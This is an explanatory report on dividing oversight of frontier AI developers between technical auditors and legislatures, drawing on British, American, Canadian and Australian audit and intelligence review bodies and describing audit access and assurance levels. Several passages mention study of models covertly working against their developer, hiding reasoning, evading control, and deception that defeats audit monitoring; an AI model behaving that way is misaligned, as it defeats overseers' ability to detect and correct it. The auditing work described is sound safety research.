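# Dividing oversight of frontier AI developers between technical auditors and legislatures

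## The bodies that check frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, legislatures, regulators and private testing organisations all have some part in overseeing them, but the people able to test a frontier model rarely hold elected office. A specialist in a government laboratory may spend weeks with an unreleased model and learn a good deal about what it does when someone tries to misuse it, but nobody elected her to say how much danger a country should accept. A member of parliament has a much better claim to say that, but has no access to the model and, in most cases, cannot judge the test results.

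In September 2026, ten members of the US House of Representatives wrote that the country could not rely on the companies' own testing and "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Two months later, the British government's testers told the Prime Minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

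### What the words mean

The cutoff for calling a company a "frontier" developer is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a large group of researchers at universities, think tanks and testing organisations, sets it at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Its definition of developers includes companies that train such a model from scratch and companies that significantly extend the abilities of an existing one, but not those that only build a product on someone else's model. Because the cutoff moves as the best systems improve, a company that stops improving its models can lose its frontier status.

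An evaluation tests what a model can or will do. For example, testers might give the model a computer network with a known flaw and record whether it breaks in. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it.) A technical audit is a larger exercise in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. This includes verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the company's figure for the computing power it used in training. The auditors may run many evaluations, but they also read internal records and interview staff.

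A developer that tests its own model is therefore evaluating it but not auditing it. Even a skilled outside researcher who tests the public product is only evaluating it, because he has no more access than any customer.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce requirements on companies. In Britain, for example, Ofcom regulates broadcasting and online services, and the Information Commissioner's Office regulates the use of personal data. A select committee is a cross-party group of parliament members who examine a department or a subject, question witnesses and publish reports. The government does not have to follow the reports' recommendations.

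Accountability here means a relation between two parties in which one must explain and justify its conduct to the other, which can question it and impose consequences. A company that voluntarily lets a laboratory test its model is not accountable to the laboratory, because the laboratory can do nothing if the company stops allowing the tests.

### Five jobs inside the word "oversight"

People who call for "more oversight" of AI may want any of five different things:

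1. **Setting the aim.** Someone decides which harms to prevent, and how much risk and cost to accept in preventing them.
2. **Setting the standard.** Someone turns the aim into a requirement definite enough for a company to meet or fail.
3. **Checking compliance.** Someone finds out whether a particular developer meets the requirement.
4. **Acting on a finding.** Someone orders a repair, delays a release, imposes a fine or withdraws a product.
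5. **Answering to the public.** Someone explains in the open why the aim, the standard and the response were what they were, to people who can make the explanation matter.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and wants to start selling it in the spring. The technology minister, with parliament's backing, has already decided that no model on open sale should let an untrained person shut down a hospital's computers, and that preventing this justifies some delay to useful products. To carry out that decision, the regulator requires a model's safeguards to withstand a team of skilled testers for 200 hours before release. Larkfield gives an audit firm the model, the training records and the logs of its own tests. The auditors get past the safeguards after 130 hours. They also discover that Larkfield already knew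 of a way round the safeguards when it publicly claimed to know of none. The regulator delays the release for six weeks, until a repaired version passes a new test. That summer, a select committee asks the minister why the policy protects hospitals but not waterworks, and asks the head of the regulator why she chose 200 hours rather than 500.

Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. If 200 hours is too short, a competent and honest auditor will pass a dangerous model. If the regulator has no power to delay a release, what the auditors find changes nothing unless Larkfield chooses to act on it. And if most citizens would think the minister's aim too timid or too strict, no amount of testing will reveal that. The auditors in the story never consider whether hospitals matter more than waterworks. Britain's National Audit Office, an older kind of public auditor, is similarly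 restricted by law from questioning the merits of policy objectives.

Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to spread quickly, say that audits need a meaningful set of safety and security standards to check against, and that companies need strong incentives to comply. They would have private auditors do most of the checking, while governments set baseline standards, supervise the auditors, penalize negligent or misleading audits, and provide democratic accountability.

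In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a comparable split for Britain in its report *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which Society for Computers & Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The government's testing institute would supply technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator would enforce the requirements. This system does not yet exist, and the committee heard evidence that developers currently set their own differing safety thresholds, judge whether their systems meet them and decide what to do about the result.

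### Who answers to whom

Besides the company, the Larkfield story involves an auditor, a regulator, a minister and a legislature. Their relationships to one another depend on the country's constitution.

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, accountability runs through something close to a single chain. Voters elect the lower house, and the government stays in office only while it keeps that house's confidence. Ministers, who normally sit in parliament, answer there for their departments, and officials answer to ministers. Regulators are somewhat independent because they draw their powers from statute and usually make individual decisions without instruction, but ministers commonly appoint their heads and select committees can call them in for questioning.

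Of these bodies, auditors are the furthest removed from voters and don't answer to them directly. A private auditor answers to its client under a contract, and to an accrediting body if the country has one, while a government tester answers to a minister.

On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee what the government's AI testers had concluded about the risk of losing control of advanced systems. The committee consists of the chairs of the select committees and questions the head of government. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand*, the testers had set out their view in a letter to him, and he had asked them to publish it. The elected members could question the person responsible for policy, but they received the testers' conclusions through him.

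The United States has no such single chain. Voters choose the President and Congress separately, and Congress can remove a President or a department head only by impeachment, not by a vote of no confidence. Federal agencies therefore answer to both the President and Congress. The President appoints and can generally dismiss the people who run executive departments. Congress writes the statutes that govern agencies, approves their funding, and can summon their officials and demand documents.

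In June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing three departments to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for early government access to them. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity met two days later, and *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides the transcript. The subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, supported the order and said that members would watch closely how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for defending critical systems, carried out its share. Congress was therefore checking how well an agency pursued an aim that the President had set by himself.

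The British and American systems have different weaknesses. British ministers must face questions from members of Parliament, but those in the governing party mostly want the government to survive. An American committee controlled by the party opposing the president may press much harder, but it cannot remove anyone from office for a bad answer. Both legislatures answer to voters at the next election, where AI is one of dozens of issues.

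### The two government testing bodies

The British testers in this report work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, as GovInsider reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that it tests leading models before and after release. Its researchers study how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well a company's safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a model could evade attempts to control it. They also advise ministers and allied governments.

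The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, that AISI has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. The committee added that Britain's regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.

The same month, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks' as Anthropic expert says tech 'could kill all humans'* cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A government spokesperson replied that AISI continued to collaborate with Anthropic and other companies, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the week before. Both statements can be true, because access is voluntary and a developer may let the institute test one model but not the next.

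Voluntary testing has had some success. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by AISI and its American counterpart that found safety problems, which the developers dealt with before release. Some experts have also opposed giving AISI regulatory powers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* describes a report, written when ministers were still drafting an AI bill, in which experts urged the government to resist calls to make AISI a regulator. They wanted it to be an independent body at arm's length from ministers, focused on the science. AISI has not become a regulator, but it is still part of its government department.

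The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, a name confirmed by NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

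The center's name partly reflects the President's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, report that an internal cable ordered the same change in the department's emails, speeches and official titles. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the center's work concerns current commercial models.

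According to NIST, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards, assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and is meant to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in August that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI work with the center. Like AISI, CAISI cannot compel any of them to hand over a model or stop them from releasing one.

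The US center is also much smaller than AISI, with an allocation of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget (Associated Press, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), another Associated Press story, reports that the center has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could soften or bury findings, while others think that closeness to the President might bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

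In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The center still publishes general guidance, and NIST lists a set of practices, under the new name, for handling incidents during training and evaluation. But to ask a developer pointed questions, a legislator needs the results for that developer's model.

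## Effectiveness and policy as separate questions

Effectiveness questions are about whether a measure achieves its aim, while policy questions are about whether the aim is right and worth the risk and cost of pursuing it. People often confuse the two in ordinary argument, but some countries have written a version of the distinction into law for public auditors and for the bodies that oversee the intelligence services.

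### Britain's public auditor

The Comptroller and Auditor General heads the National Audit Office (NAO), a British state body, independent of government, that audits public spending and reports to Parliament. Section 6 of the National Audit Act 1983 lets him examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which a department has used its resources, but gives him no right to question "the merits of the policy objectives" of that department. The section defines "policy" to include government policy that relates to the department's functions, so he can't question an objective on the ground that it is the Cabinet's rather than the department's.

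The National Audit Office's *The ‘three Es’* defines economy as keeping down the cost of resources, efficiency as the relationship between those resources and what they produce, and effectiveness as the relationship between the intended and actual results of spending. An auditor therefore needs someone else to decide the intended results before measuring effectiveness.

Suppose a government spends £300 million on free tutoring to help poorer pupils catch up in mathematics. The auditor is allowed to report that the tutors cost twice what the department expected, that a third of the places stayed empty, and that the tutored pupils did no better than the rest, but not that the government should have spent the money on school meals.

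Within that limit he has a good deal of freedom. According to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), he decides whether and when to carry out value-for-money examinations, and how many. He can also look beyond departments to other organisations that spend public money, such as NHS trusts and universities. A minister can't call off an examination, but she knows that he will take her objective as given.

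### The American auditor's wider remit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for the US Congress. *31 USC 717* (OpenJurist) requires its head, the Comptroller General, to evaluate the results of government programmes. He may start an evaluation himself, and must carry one out if either House orders it or a committee responsible for the programme requests it. *Investigating the use of public money* (U.S. Code) also directs him to investigate "all matters" related to the receipt, disbursement and use of public funds. Section 717 contains no equivalent of the British bar on questioning policy objectives.

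The GAO can also become involved before there is anything to audit. If a committee asks, the GAO must help it state its goals for a programme and work out how to assess performance against them. This includes working out what information to report, who should report it, how often, and whether a pilot test is feasible (FindLaw, *31 U.S.C. § 717*). The GAO must also help committees assess agencies' evaluations of their own programmes.

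The difference probably comes partly from the two constitutions. British ministers set most objectives with the backing of the House of Commons, so an auditor who criticised an objective would be opposing the elected majority. The GAO works for Congress, which writes many programmes' goals into statute, so when it tells a committee that a goal is unclear, it is advising its client. But the GAO's main duty is still to evaluate results, which requires a standard to compare them with. A report that a programme missed its goals answers a question about effectiveness in either country.

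### Canada's experts and parliamentarians

Intelligence services and frontier AI developers are both hard to oversee because outsiders cannot see the evidence, and few of the people cleared to see it have the expertise to judge it. For its intelligence services, Canada has responded with two review bodies, one of appointed members supported by specialist staff and one of parliamentarians.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a chair and three to six other members. After the Prime Minister consults other party leaders, the government appoints them for up to five years and cannot dismiss them at will. Under Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019), NSIRA may review anything done by Canada's security intelligence service or its signals intelligence agency, and any national security work elsewhere in the federal government. It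 may make any finding it considers appropriate, including on whether a department obeyed the law and ministerial directions, and whether the department's use of its powers was reasonable and necessary. It has a right to see any information a department holds, including legal advice, except Cabinet confidences.

Necessity is a more probing test than any in the British audit law, because a reviewer can hardly decide whether a surveillance measure was necessary without some view of how much the threat mattered.

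The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has a chair and up to ten other members, none of them ministers. Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) directs it to review the "legislative, regulatory, policy, administrative and financial framework" for national security. This framework includes the rules themselves, which NSIRA's mandate does not mention. But NSICOP may also review departments' activities, so the two bodies overlap, and both Acts direct them to cooperate so that they don't duplicate work.

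The parliamentarians on NSICOP have access to less information than the experts at NSIRA. NSICOP has no right to the identities of confidential sources, or to information about police investigations that may lead to a prosecution. A minister can also withhold certain operational secrets from NSICOP, and can block its review of a continuing operation, if he believes that doing otherwise would injure national security. A minister who withholds information must send his reasons to NSIRA, whose right of access has no such exception. NSICOP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that no minister used either power in 2025.

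NSICOP is also less parliamentary than its name suggests. By law it is not a committee of Parliament, the government can remove its members at any time, and up to three of them are unelected senators. A member who reveals a secret in the House of Commons cannot claim parliamentary privilege as a defence.

Recent amendments have not changed the two mandates. Parliament last amended the NSIRA Act in July 2022 and the NSICOP Act in August 2024. The 2024 changes affected provisions on secrecy and access. A review of the NSICOP Act was due to begin five years after the Act came into force, and it was three years overdue when NSICOP complained about the delay in its 2025 report.

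In its *Letters to the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security*, NSIRA proposes replacing its members with a single commissioner who would report directly to Parliament, as the Auditor General does. It also wants to be able to compel testimony and documents from individuals during reviews, a power it currently has only when investigating complaints.

NSIRA and NSICOP mostly look at what has already happened, and they can only report and recommend. Wark explains in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* that a separate official, the Intelligence Commissioner, has a part in deciding whether certain planned activities go ahead. The commissioner can approve an activity or decline to, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). Anyone who borrows the Canadian model for AI would still need to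 decide who, if anyone, can stop a release.

### Australia's overlapping remits

Australia's expert reviewer is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who can compel evidence. Under a 1986 statute, the Inspector-General reviews whether the country's intelligence agencies obey the law and ministerial directions, act with propriety and respect human rights.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) draws its members from both elected houses. The Intelligence Services Act 2001 originally made the committee responsible for reviewing the intelligence agencies' administration and spending, but barred it from reviewing particular operations, sources and methods. Parliament also barred its own committee from reviewing the agencies' priorities for gathering intelligence, although those priorities are about as purely a matter of policy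 as anything in the field.

Parliament amended both statutes in December 2025 through the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Inspector-General and the committee already oversaw six intelligence agencies. The new law extends both remits to the criminal intelligence commission, the financial intelligence agency, the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs (Parliament of Australia, *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025*, 2025). The last three also do a lot of other work, and the extension covers only their "intelligence functions" (PJCIS, 2025). In its *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* (PJCIS, 2025), the committee recommended that the government clearly define which Home Affairs functions that meant.

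The 2025 law also lets the committee review proposed counter-terrorism and national security legislation, which gives it a larger part in policy. The law brings the overseers closer together too, and in his *Tabling Statement* Senator Ciccone welcomes its provisions for sharing information and, where appropriate, briefing the committee. A third overseer, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, is an appointed expert who considers whether security laws remain necessary and proportionate. In Australia, an unelected official therefore examines the merits of legislation, while the elected committee's founding statute kept it from examining intelligence priorities.

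The intelligence laws all separate effectiveness from policy less sharply than the British audit statute does. They give each body a main area of responsibility but allow some overlap.

### The argument for separation

One reason to keep the two questions apart is credibility. An auditor's report is most useful when it persuades people who dislike the result, and they will accept it only if they believe she would have reported the same result for the other party's policy. If she also argues that the policy's aim is wrong, its supporters have a reason to distrust her measurements. Departments may also be more willing to share files with someone who can't use them to attack the policy itself.

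The other half of the case is that legislatures should make the value judgements. Deciding how much privacy to give up for security, or how much delay to accept for safety, means deciding whose losses count for more, and technical training gives nobody a special right to make that choice. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, but they cannot remove an auditor, whose job is protected so that she can report unwelcome facts. That protection would make her a poor person to choose the country's aims.

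Both halves of the argument depend on the assumption that one party can first state the aim and another can then measure the result. This assumption holds well enough for the tutoring scheme but is harder to defend in the cases below.

### When nobody has stated a measurable aim

In another version of the Larkfield story, the minister never mentions hospitals, the regulator never mentions 200 hours of testing, and the law requires only that the model be "acceptably safe". If the auditors break the safeguards after 130 hours, has Larkfield passed?

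Auditors cannot say whether safeguards perform acceptably without deciding what "acceptably" means, which is a policy question. If they decide that 100 hours is enough, they have made policy while appearing only to measure. They could instead report that the safeguards lasted 130 hours and that nobody has said how long they should last. This is less satisfying to read, but it leaves the choice with the people responsible for it. Britain's auditor could properly do the same, since saying that an objective is too vague to assess does not question its merits. In the United States, the GAO can help earlier by working with a committee to make a vague goal measurable, while the members still decide what the goal is.

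A proposal in The MJ, a British local government magazine, would create an audit office for "efficiency, effectiveness and equity". Equity can be a question of either effectiveness or policy, depending on whether ministers have set a goal for it. An auditor can find out which districts received the money and, if ministers have promised to halve the spending gap between rich and poor districts, whether they did. Without such a promise, she can call the distribution unfair only by applying her own idea of fairness.

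Legislators sometimes have to act without good measurements. NSICOP's annual report summarises its review of "lawful access", meaning the interception of communications with legal authority. The review examined how effectively the government dealt with obstacles to interception and how it balanced security against privacy. NSICOP found that the security agencies do not systematically track how often technology frustrates their investigations or how often they get round the problem, but it still made seven recommendations, including new legislation. The committee had no such records from which to learn the scale of the problem, but it had evidence that the problem was serious and judged that waiting would be worse than acting. Parliamentarians can reasonably act on that basis, though an auditor would be uncomfortable doing so.

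NSICOP has modest means for establishing facts. Its Secretariat plans for 12 staff and about C$3.5 million in 2026–27, and is cutting its spending on outside expertise. A committee can examine effectiveness as well as policy, but it needs people who can do the work.

### When a safeguard works but its aim is bad

Suppose that Larkfield's safeguards work perfectly. The model refuses to discuss software flaws with anyone outside a list of approved companies, and no tester can get round the refusal. The list contains banks and defence contractors but no hospitals, so the people who defend hospital computers get no help from the model. The safeguard would still pass an audit of whether it enforces the list.

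The auditors have done their job in this case, and somebody else has to ask about the list. But a clean audit can make the whole arrangement look respectable, because most people who hear that a safeguard passed will not ask what it was for. Auditors can reduce this danger without judging the aim by stating in their report what the aim was, who chose it and what they did not examine.

A Canadian case shows how one body's findings about conduct can inform another's questions about a mandate. According to the law firm Carters, a parliamentary committee studying Islamophobia concluded that a tax agency unit that audits charities had shown structural bias against Muslim charities, whether or not anyone intended it. The committee recommended better data, independent review of the agency's decisions, and a review of the unit's mandate in light of the findings of the National Security and Intelligence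 Review Agency (NSIRA), which was examining the unit and published its report in October 2025. Checking whether staff followed the mandate would not reveal the problem if the mandate itself steered auditors towards one religion's charities.

This case supports the separation only if someone on the policy side takes up the policy question. Here, a committee was willing to ask about the unit's mandate. Many arrangements never attract that much political interest, and if the auditor doesn't question a bad aim either, it stays in place.

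### When a finding amounts to a verdict

Some technical findings undermine most of a policy without questioning its objective. If an auditor reports that a £2 billion programme has achieved none of its aims and that no affordable change would help, she has not judged the merits of the objective, but everyone will still read her report as a verdict on the minister's policy. The British limit permits such a report because the Act protects the objective, not the government's method of reaching it. The Act does not require her to soften her findings to avoid embarrassing the minister.

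The British testers' letter to the Prime Minister is close to this kind of finding. Its warning about current safety techniques is a claim about the state of the evidence. For a government that already regards loss of control as intolerable, that claim is almost enough to decide that developers should not build much more capable systems. A government counting on better techniques arriving in time could accept the warning and still let them proceed, but the minister would then have to defend taking a known risk.

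British departments have a procedure for a similar conflict. Each has an accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for value for money. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said in PoliticsHome's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* that these officials have always had to balance that role against their duty to carry out policy and support ministers. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is poor value can ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official carries out the plan and the minister takes responsibility for it. Neither has to change their opinion, and the procedure leaves a record of who decided what.

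American surveillance law shows what can happen when experts go on to recommend policy. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan panel of presidentially appointed specialists, recommended that Congress restrict a programme that collects data from American technology companies. The panel split three to two, according to The Wall Street Journal's *US Spying Law Threatens Privacy* (2023), and its report was a setback for the Biden administration, which wanted Congress to renew the programme with few changes. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board also studied the programme, assessing how effective the collection was and how national security would be affected if agents needed a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

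Experts can estimate how many useful searches a warrant rule would prevent. Deciding whether the added privacy is worth losing those searches takes a value judgement, so any recommendation for or against the rule contains one, even if unstated. Specialists can disagree on that judgement, so a three-to-two vote among them is roughly what one would expect. Such a vote gives both sides in Congress an expert to quote, which lends some support to the worry about credibility. But this is a single case, and the privacy board's members were doing their job, which was to weigh privacy against security.

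Other evidence points away from a strict ban on auditors commenting on policy. The GAO works without one, and NSIRA may assess reasonableness and necessity. Neither arrangement would make much sense if commenting on policy always destroyed an auditor's standing. Secure tenure, independent funding and reporting measurements separately from recommendations may protect credibility about as well as silence does. The case for leaving the final value judgement to elected representatives is stronger than the case for a ban, but it does not require experts to stay silent about what a choice involves.

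### What changes with a private developer

Public auditors examine how public money is spent, so the NAO could check whether the AI Security Institute's budget buys useful testing. The 1983 Act gives it no comparable power to examine OpenAI or Anthropic, which get their money mainly from investors and customers. The U.S. Comptroller General has slightly broader powers. Under the U.S. Code, he can subpoena records from people outside government, but only if a law or an agreement already gives him access to them. A government contract might give him access to some of a developer's records, but not to its safety work in general.

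The intelligence model has a similar gap. NSIRA has a right of access to information that federal departments hold, and its reviewers can compare an agency's conduct with its minister's directions, but no minister directs Anthropic on what its models should be for.

The larger difference is who sets the objectives. When the NAO takes a department's objective as given, it defers to ministers who answer to an elected house, whereas an auditor who does the same for a developer defers to a company. The developer's objectives include its risk threshold, the level of danger at which it must add safeguards, delay or stop. An auditor can usefully check whether the company respects that threshold. But if the auditor must also stay silent about the threshold itself, a rule meant to protect democratic choices protects the company's choices instead.

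A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, can fix this by setting the aim, which auditors may then reasonably take as given. Until that happens, auditors could also help by saying whether they think the company's own aim is adequate. The argument that value judgements belong to elected members is no reason for auditors to stay silent here, because no elected member has made the judgement. Credibility is still some reason for restraint, since a company will find it easier to dismiss an auditor who sounds like a campaigner. An auditor could address that concern by reporting her opinion of the threshold separately from her finding on whether the company kept to it.

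Canada's lawful access review describes what happens when public bodies depend on private companies and no legislature has set the terms. Canadian law did not require communications companies to maintain the ability to intercept messages for the authorities. NSICOP found that the agencies had therefore developed "foundational policies" themselves, including ways of paying the companies to keep cooperating, without principles set by ministers and Parliament. It asked for a statute defining which companies were covered, setting technical standards and naming a national authority, while leaving encryption alone. The government would also have to decide whether to compensate the companies. The government agreed with that recommendation only in part.

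## What a technical audit can establish

Once somebody has set the aim and turned it into a requirement, an auditor has to find out whether the developer meets it. How far others can rely on her finding depends on what the developer let her see, how long she spent looking, and how much she had to accept without checking.

### From claim to finding

An audit needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, and "our model is safe" is too vague. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the testing organisation Apollo Research, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will check four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to do this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal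 use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. The first is harder to settle because Apollo would have to work out what kinds of behaviour a very large amount of training rewarded.

Some claims are matters of fact, such as Larkfield's claim that it knew of no way round its safeguards. To judge practices, though, the auditor needs a standard, such as the 200 hours of testing that Larkfield's regulator required. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors take standards from regulations, industry practice or the company's own published policies. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

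The auditor and the company then agree on access. With "black-box" access, she sends the model questions and reads its replies, much as a customer would. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals. "White-box" access lets her see all of them, including the weights (the numbers set in training) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer). She may also need documents, logs and time with staff.

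Companies worry that information they share with auditors could leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored laptops, but they also want test environments that the company cannot observe, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 between developers and evaluators, in which one proposal for protecting trade secrets was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which would also let those employees see the tests.

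Auditors test the model with private sets of questions, and skilled attackers try to make it misbehave. The auditors may test a version without safeguards to learn the worst it can do, then attack the version with safeguards to learn how much of that the safeguards fail to block. They also have to confirm that the model they were given is the one customers will use.

Testing a model cannot show whether the company ran the checks it claims to have run, or whether a manager overruled the result. To find out, auditors read release checklists, incident reports and decision logs, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and interview people. Larkfield's auditors broke the safeguards by testing, but they learned from the company's logs that it had known about a flaw. Interviews are weaker evidence. Apollo may publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests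 to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Before the auditors finish, the company gets a chance to correct factual errors. If it has refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should count the refusal against it. The report should give the scope of the audit, anything the auditors left out, their conclusions and reasoning, and how confident they are. Readers can learn little from a statement that the auditors found no way round the safeguards unless they know how long the auditors tried.

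### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want audits to check a developer's practices as well as its claims and to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from widespread use, such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues argue for looking beyond the model mainly because an audit can be right about what it examined and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error. Suppose Larkfield's auditors give the model on sale a clean report. The company's engineers may be using a stronger model internally with no safeguards. Larkfield may relax a filter a week later, or connect the model to a new tool, changing the risk the model poses. A customer may build the model into a program that chains many steps together and produces a result the model would have refused to give in a single conversation.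 Or a thief may copy the weights from a poorly guarded training system and run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company cannot account for a large share of its chips' time, it may have trained an undisclosed model, or it may not know what its own teams are doing. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff feel able to object to one.

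A wider scope makes measurement harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, says that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing several agents together adds more sources of variation, and she sums this up as "a mess." Auditors who look at the whole company are more likely to examine what matters, but may be able to say less about it precisely.

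### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for frontier developers.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Example of a conclusion it permits | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with the option of switching off some safeguards; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
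| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
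| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | The company is complying with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the company's safety, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

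At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them and that the parts they sampled resemble the rest. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-organised lie. Auditors don't have a good chance of detecting most concealment until AAL-3. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

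Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

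The levels that could detect a developer determined to deceive its auditors are therefore still research projects. At the other end, an AAL-1 engagement is so limited that some other fields would not call it an audit. The scheme's designers acknowledge that it is a preliminary sketch and propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Even so, a stated level would help readers spot overclaims. If a company says that a three-week audit proved it has no secret models, readers can see from the table that it couldn't have.

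### How much access is enough

Developers want to give auditors as little access as possible, and auditors usually ask for more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors in three tasks whose answers were already known. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large the probe was, and ran each combination 64 times.

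A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers started with only the model's final answer, then added its raw score or word probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output.

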